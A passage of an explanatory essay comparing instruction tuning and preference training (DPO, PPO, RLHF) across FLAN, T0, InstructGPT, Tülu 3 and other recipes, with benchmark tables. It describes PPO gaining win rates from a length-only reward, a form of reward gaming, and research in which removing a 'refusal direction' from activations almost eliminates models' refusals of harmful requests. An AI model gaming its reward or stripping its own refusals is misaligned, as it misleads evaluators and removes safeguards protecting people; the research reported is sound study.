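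−log σ( β log( p(y⁺ | x) / p_SFT(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( p(y⁻ | x) / p_SFT(y⁻ | x) ) )

Here p is the model in training, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Relative to the SFT model, training raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The language model serves as its own reward model, and training looks like ordinary supervised learning on pairs of answers. The developer does not have to sample new answers or tune a reinforcement learning algorithm.

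*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports that DPO matched or beat RLHF methods, including PPO, with almost no tuning. In the AlpacaFarm simulation, DPO and PPO had the same win rate, 46.8%. Dubois and colleagues did not have people judge DPO, and PPO was the method that gained most when people replaced the simulated annotators, so PPO could still have a small advantage.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) at the Allen Institute for AI ran a second test in *Tülu 3*. They tried PPO, DPO and some variants on the same early supervised model with the same set of comparisons, and averaged the scores over a suite of mostly knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding tests.

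| Method | Average score, range over settings tried |
|---|---|
| Supervised model, no comparisons | 55.7 |
| PPO (2 settings) | 54.5–55.5 |
| DPO (1 setting) | 55.2 |
| DPO normalized for answer length (6 settings) | 46.8–57.3 |

PPO at its better setting and plain DPO scored 0.3 points apart, while changing the settings of a single method moved the score by ten points. Neither PPO nor plain DPO beat the supervised model on this average, and length-normalized DPO did so only slightly. Training on comparisons appears to add little to a model's scores on academic tests, whichever algorithm uses them.

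### Preference training in a recent open recipe

The same kind of training has a much larger effect on open-ended requests. Tülu 3 applies three stages to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models: supervised fine-tuning, length-normalized DPO, and a form of reinforcement learning that gives a reward only when a program can verify the answer, as with a mathematics problem. Lambert and colleagues published scores for the 405-billion-parameter model after each stage. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

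| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 30.4% | 49.8% | 51.4% |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 82.4% | 85.0% | 86.0% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 84.4% | 86.6% | 87.0% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 55.7% | 55.4% | 55.5% |
| MATH | 63.4% | 59.9% | 67.3% |
| Safety, average of six tests | 87.7% | 85.5% | 86.7% |

DPO raised the model's average score on nine benchmarks, excluding safety, by 2.7 points, and four fifths of that rise came from AlpacaEval. Mathematics and safety scores fell. The third stage, the only one with reinforcement learning, restored the mathematics score and added less than two points on open-ended requests. In this recipe, nearly all the improvement as a general assistant after supervised fine-tuning therefore came from DPO's training on comparisons, not from reinforcement learning.

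The size of the gain is fairly consistent across recipes. DPO raised the largest Tülu 3 model's AlpacaEval score by 0.82 in log-odds. The Olmo 3 scores that Graf and colleagues published in 2026 rose from 23.9% after supervised fine-tuning to 42.8% after DPO, a gain of 0.87 in log-odds. Both gains are slightly below the 1.02 from OpenAI's study and well above the 0.43 from AlpacaFarm.

These models also learned from stronger ones, but they still benefited from feedback. Lambert and colleagues kept existing answers written by people or leading models, and used GPT-4o to write many of the rest. The supervised model still gained nearly 20 points from training on comparisons. GPT-4o produced these comparisons by rating four models' answers to each request for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. A GPT-4 model also judges AlpacaEval, so the training may have fitted the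 judge's preferences more closely than it would fit a person's. AlpacaFarm gives some idea of the effect. When people judged the answers, a PPO model trained on GPT-4's choices had a win rate of 50%, compared with 44% for the SFT model and 55% for the model trained on human choices.

Lambert and colleagues varied the data within each stage as well. Removing WildChat, a set of real users' conversations with chatbots, from the supervised data cut the 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval win rate from 12.4% to 7.5%, a log-odds loss of about 0.56. For DPO, adding new requests improved the results, but building six times as many pairs from the same 64,000 requests did not. DPO also worked better when one answer in some of the pairs came from the model being trained, which supports Schulman's view that a model learns best from answers close to its own.

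### How much of the gain was length

PPO almost always lengthens answers. AlpacaFarm's SFT model wrote 278 characters on average. Best-of-16 sampling raised this to 570 and PPO to 637 (the paper labels the last figure "tokens", but the models could write at most 300 tokens). When asked for five common causes of stress, the SFT model listed them in one sentence, while the PPO model explained each one.

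In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement is due to this by running PPO on 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with three sets of comparisons. WebGPT has human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack has technical answers from Stack Exchange, judged by readers' upvotes. RLCD has conversations for which a language model wrote a deliberately better and a deliberately worse reply.

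*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) grouped answers from before and after PPO by length, in groups 20 tokens wide, and compared reward-model scores only within each group. If PPO improved answers in ways other than length, the scores should rise within groups too. The rise within groups was 53% of the total rise on Stack, 27% on RLCD and 2% on WebGPT.

They then threw out the reward model altogether and trained with PPO on a formula that considers only length:

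R(y) = 1 − | length(y) / L − 1 |

The reward is highest when the answer has exactly L tokens, where L is between 120 and 250 depending on the dataset. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, as judged by simulated annotators, with the average answer length in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO with a learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
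| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of 8 SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |
| Length formula, no penalty for leaving the SFT model | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |

The length formula contains no information about quality, yet as a reward it matched a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. This is reason for serious caution about any RLHF gain measured by win rate, including OpenAI's. But the last two rows are evidence that the judges did not simply reward length. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than the length formula did but gave hardly any advantage. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the SFT model prevents repetitive padding, so the model can reach the target length only by writing something more descriptive.

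The finding also partly reflects weak reward models. On WebGPT, the reward model picked the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time. When the researchers balanced the training pairs so that the longer answer was no more likely to win, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance, so it had learned little except length. Tülu 3's larger set of comparisons and length-normalized training produced a gain that remains after AlpacaEval's length correction, so the pessimistic reading does not apply to every recipe.

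Answer length matters in the comparison with FLAN. If much of what RLHF does is lengthen answers sensibly, it supplies something that a FLAN-tuned model plainly lacks, but demonstrations of the right length also supply it, at lower cost.

### Comparisons without written answers

InstructGPT used both demonstrations and comparisons, while Anthropic relied much more on comparisons. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained language models to act as assistants with a preference model (another name for a reward model) and reinforcement learning. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, each item in the data was a prompt with two model-written responses, and a crowdworker marked the more helpful or the more harmless one, depending on the task. The workers did not have to write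 the assistant's answers, though for the harmlessness data they did write prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour.

*Constitutional AI* reports that this training markedly improved the models' ability to follow instructions. Bai and colleagues also report gains on almost all their academic language tests, where OpenAI had reported losses. They updated the preference model and the assistant every week with new comparisons, so people always judged answers near the current model's best.

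This does not show that comparisons alone can produce an assistant, because crowdworkers' preferences help only if the model produces some answers worth choosing. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic had already turned base models into passable assistants with 14 invented conversations, which are demonstrations. A few examples may be enough to start, though, and this evidence suggests that comparisons can then teach much of what OpenAI taught with 12,725 answers written by paid contractors. LIMA is evidence in the other direction, since it used demonstrations and no comparisons. Demonstrations and comparisons seem to be partial substitutes when the base model has already learned what a good answer looks like.

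Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence between the trained model and its starting point, so doubling the gain in reward required about four times the divergence. Small changes to a good starting model bring most of the early gain, which is one reason the quality of the model produced by the supervised stage matters.

### A task collection followed by feedback

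The most informative experiment would be to apply RLHF to a FLAN-tuned model. AlpacaFarm, Tülu 3 and the experiments by Singhal and colleagues all started feedback training from models already tuned, at least in part, on open-ended requests. The effect of RLHF on a FLAN-tuned model therefore has to be inferred from how RLHF works, and it depends on how often the model would write a full answer by chance.

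Suppose a model like FLAN gives a proper answer to an open-ended request once in 1,000 attempts. A run as long as OpenAI's would then contain about 256 good answers, each scoring far higher than the answers around it. Most requests would never receive a good answer in training, but PPO updates one model on all requests, so each good answer would make similar answers to other requests more likely. That might be enough to start a steady improvement. At a rate of one in a million, the run would probably contain no good answer. FLAN's carrot story suggests that its rate was not zero, at least with a minimum length imposed.

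The reward model is a separate problem. Contractors comparing a FLAN-tuned model's answers would often have chosen between two short phrases, such as "find a mentor" and "change jobs", and a reward model trained on those choices would have learned nothing about well-organised advice. OpenAI could have avoided this by reusing the reward model it had trained on its SFT models' answers. Collecting new comparisons every week, as Anthropic did, might also have worked, with slightly fuller answers winning each round.

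In the length experiments, PPO raised win rates with a formula that rewards longer text, so it could probably also train a FLAN-tuned model not to stop after a few words. The improvement may be limited, because the gains largely disappeared on two of the three datasets without the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. For a FLAN-tuned model, that penalty would pull the answers back towards one-word labels.

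## How much depended on the underlying model

OpenAI built its assistants on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, whereas Google built FLAN on LaMDA-PT and BigScience built T0 on T5. If LaMDA-PT and T5 were too weak to support an assistant, better data and human feedback would not have turned FLAN and T0 into one. This explanation is more plausible for T0, which has 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3.

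### Model size

FLAN's instruction tuning helped only the two largest of the five Google models tested on unseen tasks. It hurt the three smaller ones, which had between 422 million and 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues suggested that the training tasks had filled the small models' capacity, but they did not test this.

Instruction tuning did help other groups' small models. T0 generalized to new tasks at 11 billion parameters, and Kung and Peng's T5 models did so at 770 million. Wang and colleagues found that small models gained the most. Training on the Tülu mixture raised LLaMA's MMLU score by 13.3 points at 7 billion parameters, 7.0 at 13 billion, 3.1 at 30 billion and 0.5 at 65 billion. The largest model could already answer most of the questions that tuning helped the smaller ones answer. The result from Google is therefore probably specific to the small models and tasks Google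 tested, and is poor evidence that T0 was too small to follow instructions.

OpenAI's smallest InstructGPT is better evidence about assistants. It has 1.3 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as T0, yet contractors preferred its answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This shows that a model much smaller than T0 could learn to give answers that people wanted. It does not show that the small model was a good assistant by later standards, since plain GPT-3 was a weak baseline on customers' requests, or that size is unimportant among models with the same fine-tuning.

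OpenAI also trained the full-size GPT-3 on FLAN's data. That model still lost about 70% of its comparisons with the SFT model, so a large base model did not make up for the shortcomings of FLAN's task collection.

### The same data on four base models

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four base models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on the Tülu mixture, which combines academic tasks, human-written conversations and answers from OpenAI's models. OPT and LLaMA come from Meta, and Pythia comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The win rates are against text-davinci-003, as judged by GPT-4.

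| Base model | Pretraining tokens | AlpacaEval win rate | MMLU | Arithmetic word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 23.5% | 34.8% | 16.0% |
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 25.9% | 32.6% | 13.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | 1.0 trillion | 48.6% | 44.8% | 25.0% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2.0 trillion | 57.3% | 49.2% | 37.0% |

Moving from Pythia to LLaMA-2 adds 1.47 on the log-odds scale. OpenAI's RLHF added 1.02 to its SFT model, and feedback added less than that in the later recipes. A better base model of the same size can therefore add more than the whole feedback stage.

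Wang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the amount of pretraining text. But more text did not always give better results. OPT was trained on fewer tokens than Pythia and beat it on open-ended requests, though it lost on the other five tests of ability. The quality of the text may also matter, but the experiment did not vary it separately.

FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, does not look weak judged by how much text it was trained on. Google pretrained it on 2.49 trillion tokens, more than Meta used for LLaMA-2, although the two companies split text into tokens differently. The text included dialogue and web pages containing code, so it covered some of what a later assistant would need.

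The fine-tuning data made a larger difference than the base model in these experiments. LLaMA 7B won 3.1% of its comparisons after training on FLAN V2 alone, while Pythia, a much weaker base model, won 23.5% after training on the mixture. Replacing FLAN V2 with Open Assistant on LLaMA 7B raised the log-odds of winning by 3.5, more than twice the gap between Pythia and LLaMA-2. That ratio depends on which datasets and models are compared, so it isn't a general rule. If the comparison included a base model from 2019, for example, the choice of base model might matter much more.

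Making LLaMA larger helped some kinds of data more than others:

| Training data | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN V2 | 3.1% | 3.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Human-written mixture | 28.7% | 35.0% | 38.3% | 43.4% |
| Tülu mixture | 48.6% | 56.5% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| ShareGPT | 62.4% | 70.5% | 69.1% | 73.6% |

Increasing the number of parameters nearly tenfold raised scores by 0.5 to 0.65 in log-odds for the three datasets tested at every size. Doubling the size of models tuned on FLAN V2 brought almost no gain, and a 13-billion-parameter model tuned on ShareGPT beat the 65-billion-parameter Tülu. GPT-4's bias toward long answers probably favoured ShareGPT, which has the longest answers, but it would not explain why FLAN V2 models gained so little from size.

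### GPT-3.5 and the gap to ChatGPT

The best model in the Tülu study, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA tuned on ShareGPT, won 73.6% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, while ChatGPT won 83.6%. The gap is 0.60 in log-odds, which is within the range that feedback has added elsewhere. RLHF alone could explain it, since the LLaMA model had only supervised fine-tuning.

The gap on other tests is harder to put down to feedback:

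| Model | MMLU | Arithmetic word problems | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B, untuned | 58.7% | 50.0% | 46.9% |
| LLaMA 65B, tuned on ShareGPT | 61.3% | 59.0% | 56.2% |
| ChatGPT | 67.9% | 76.0% | 88.4% |

Training on comparisons added little to academic scores in the Tülu 3 experiments, so RLHF is unlikely to have produced a 32-point lead in coding. Better pretraining is a more plausible cause, though OpenAI may also have used more code in fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues could not rule out that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on some of the test questions.

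OpenAI has disclosed little about how it pretrained GPT-3.5. In its model index for researchers, it described the GPT-3.5 series as trained on a mixture of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021, but did not give the number of parameters or tokens, or the proportion of code. Google's web data also contained code, so the presence of code alone does not distinguish GPT-3.5 from FLAN's base model.

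The index also listed text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model built on code-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 base model for code completion. In the Self-Instruct evaluation, the share of acceptable answers was 14 percentage points higher for text-davinci-002 than for text-davinci-001. The index listed the same fine-tuning method for both models, so the newer base model may explain part of the gain, though OpenAI could also have changed the fine-tuning data.

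Schulman has since played down how much a base model of this quality depended on OpenAI's resources. According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a written summary of a later interview, he said a few people could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019 with "full hindsight", which would include knowing which data and methods to use. He also pointed to nanoGPT, a small program written by one person that trains GPT-style models on a single machine.

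A short program can still need a lot of computation to train a model. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and the summary does not estimate the budget or the amount of data Schulman had in mind. TeamDay concludes that the barrier was knowledge and conviction, not computation, which goes further than the quoted remark. Even if Schulman is right, his small team would have had to build a strong base model. The remark suggests that building one was possible in principle before FLAN and T0, but does not establish whether a weaker one would have been enough.

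### Base models pretrained on ChatGPT's answers

Developers collect much of their pretraining data from the web, and since November 2022 people have posted large numbers of ChatGPT conversations there. A base model trained on those pages has already learned to predict an assistant's replies. A little fine-tuning, or just a prompt, may now bring out behaviour that it would not have brought out in 2021.

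The earlier invented example shows how large the effect could be. If a base model answers a request for career ideas properly 1% of the time, fine-tuning that makes such answers 1,000 times as likely relative to everything else raises that to about 91%. If the base model had never seen a chatbot transcript and answered properly only 0.01% of the time, the same fine-tuning would raise that to about 9%. An experimenter who saw only the tuned models would conclude that this training was nearly sufficient in the first case and nearly useless in the second.

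Outsiders often can't tell whether a base model's training data contains such text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that nobody can rule it out for recent base models such as Llama or Mistral. For comparison it uses davinci-002, an older OpenAI model that it treats as uncontaminated. Some developers also add instructions deliberately. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2 describes mixing "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into pretraining. *The Unconditioned Distribution of Current Open LLMs* (2024), a blog post about the text that open models produce without a prompt, infers from Llama 3's output that Meta did something similar, but reports no confirmation from Meta.

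The closest available measurement of the effect concerns refusals. *Base LLMs refuse too* gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and counted as refusals the answers that began with phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B date from after ChatGPT's release. LLaMA 7B does not, but it also refused about half of the requests.

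The models differed more in how they refused than in how often. The two newer models often refused in the style of a chat model, while LLaMA's refusals were short and blunt, and in some it claimed not to understand the request. The researchers also calculated a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) for harmful and harmless requests. Removing that direction from the newer base models almost eliminated their refusals, as it does in chat models, but removing it from LLaMA did not. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism in the newer models and to have changed more in the older one.

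This is what we would expect if ChatGPT's text had taught the newer models to refuse, but the researchers say they have not shown it conclusively. LLaMA was also less capable, and Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. A commenter on the post tested Pythia 12B, which EleutherAI pretrained on text collected before ChatGPT. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only labels for a user and an assistant. When a sentence in the prompt described a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, though often by claiming incompetence. A base model could therefore associate the assistant role with declining some requests without having trained on ChatGPT's text.

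Evidence about the names models give themselves is weaker. *Who do LLMs self identify as* asked 190 models short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages. About 60% gave a name other than their own at least once, most often ChatGPT or Claude, but the median model did so in fewer than 1% of its answers. The survey has no separate figure for base models, and a tuned model could have learned the name ChatGPT from fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) found such confusion in about 26% of the models it covered and attributed it mainly to hallucination, not to copying.

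Post-2022 text may also have contributed less to the assistant's character than these worries imply. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports finding a direction associated with the assistant persona in the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then adding it to the activations of the base versions. With this direction added, the base models mostly wrote as helpful human characters when completing sentences about their own purpose. The paper concludes that the association with being an AI comes largely from later training. Both base models are recent enough that their data could include ChatGPT's conversations, but their idea of a helpful character seems to come mostly from text about people.

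### Which experiments this weakens

The experiments most relevant to FLAN used older base models. OpenAI's comparison and Self-Instruct started from GPT-3. The Tülu team's twelve-dataset comparison, AlpacaFarm and LIMA started from the first LLaMA. The mixing study by Wang, Li and colleagues used Llama-2, whose pretraining data ends in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, according to *Base LLMs refuse too*.

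| Experiment | Base models | Could ChatGPT's answers be in the pretraining data? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's FLAN and T0 comparison; Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | No |
| Tülu dataset comparison; LIMA; AlpacaFarm | LLaMA | No |
| Mixing academic and open-ended data | Llama-2 | No, if the reported cutoff is right |
| Training on answers alone, Hewitt and colleagues | Llama-2 and OLMo | Not for Llama-2; possible for OLMo |
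| URIAL | Llama-2 and Mistral | Not for Llama-2; possible for Mistral |
| Training on answers alone, An and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral | Yes |
| Chat template tests; Tülu 3; TurnWise | Llama 3 models and Olmo 3 | Yes |

Chatbot transcripts in pretraining data cast the most doubt on An and colleagues' claim that pretrained models can already follow instructions, because such transcripts would teach that ability. Their finding may be true of models from 2024 but not of GPT-3. Comparisons within the later studies are more reliable. Yun and colleagues, for instance, trained the same model with and without a chat template, so any contamination affected both copies.

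Hewitt and colleagues' results suggest that online conversations in the pretraining data had little effect on their method. After training on answers alone, Llama-2 and OLMo had almost the same win rate, although OLMo's pretraining data could have included conversations that people had posted online. The two models differ in other ways, so the similar win rates do not rule out that such text contributed.

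### An assistant without the modern web

One way to avoid chatbot transcripts is to pretrain on text from long before chatbots. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter base model pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. To make it conversational, they fine-tuned it in a simple chat format on pairs of requests and answers extracted from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. This stage resembles instruction tuning with open-ended data and used no modern conversations.

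The model then wrote answers to new requests and learned from comparisons made by Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's models. Claude's average rating of how well the answers followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The initial 2.0 is the better guide to what old text and old demonstrations can produce without a modern assistant's help, and it is low. The rise to 3.4 shows that a base model with no chatbot transcripts in its pretraining data can learn to follow instructions much better, but Claude's comparisons also introduced modern preferences. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version picked up a habit of answering in lists.

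Levine and colleagues had trouble keeping later text out of the training data, and the model knows some details of the Second World War and its aftermath. They also pretrained an identical model on modern web text, but compared the two only on benchmarks. Giving both the same conversational training would show how much the modern web contributes to an assistant. Others could at least try FLAN-style tasks on the old-text model, which is available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Willison, 2026).

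### What the public could use

A model that nobody can try cannot become a popular assistant, however good it is. The five systems differed a great deal in this respect:

| System | What was available | When |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN, 137B | Code for loading the training data, but not the model | 2021 |
| T0 | The model, free to download | October 2021 |
| InstructGPT | Paid access through OpenAI's API | A beta in early 2021; the default from January 2022 |
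| Flan-T5, up to 11B | The model, free to download | October 2022 |
| ChatGPT | A free website | November 2022 |

The public never got to judge FLAN because Google did not release it, but T0 was free more than a year before ChatGPT appeared and still attracted little attention as an assistant. Using T0 meant running 11 billion parameters, about 22 gigabytes even at two bytes each, or finding a hosted copy. These obstacles would have deterred the public but not developers, who could have built a chatbot on T0 if its answers had been good enough. Flan-T5, which applied Google's expanded FLAN collection to T5, was also available in much smaller sizes, yet it too was released without a chat product.

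Access also affected the training data. Most of the requests used in the later stages of InstructGPT's training came from customers using OpenAI's Playground. Google had no public FLAN users to collect requests from, and BigScience could not see what people asked the copies of T0 they ran on their own machines.
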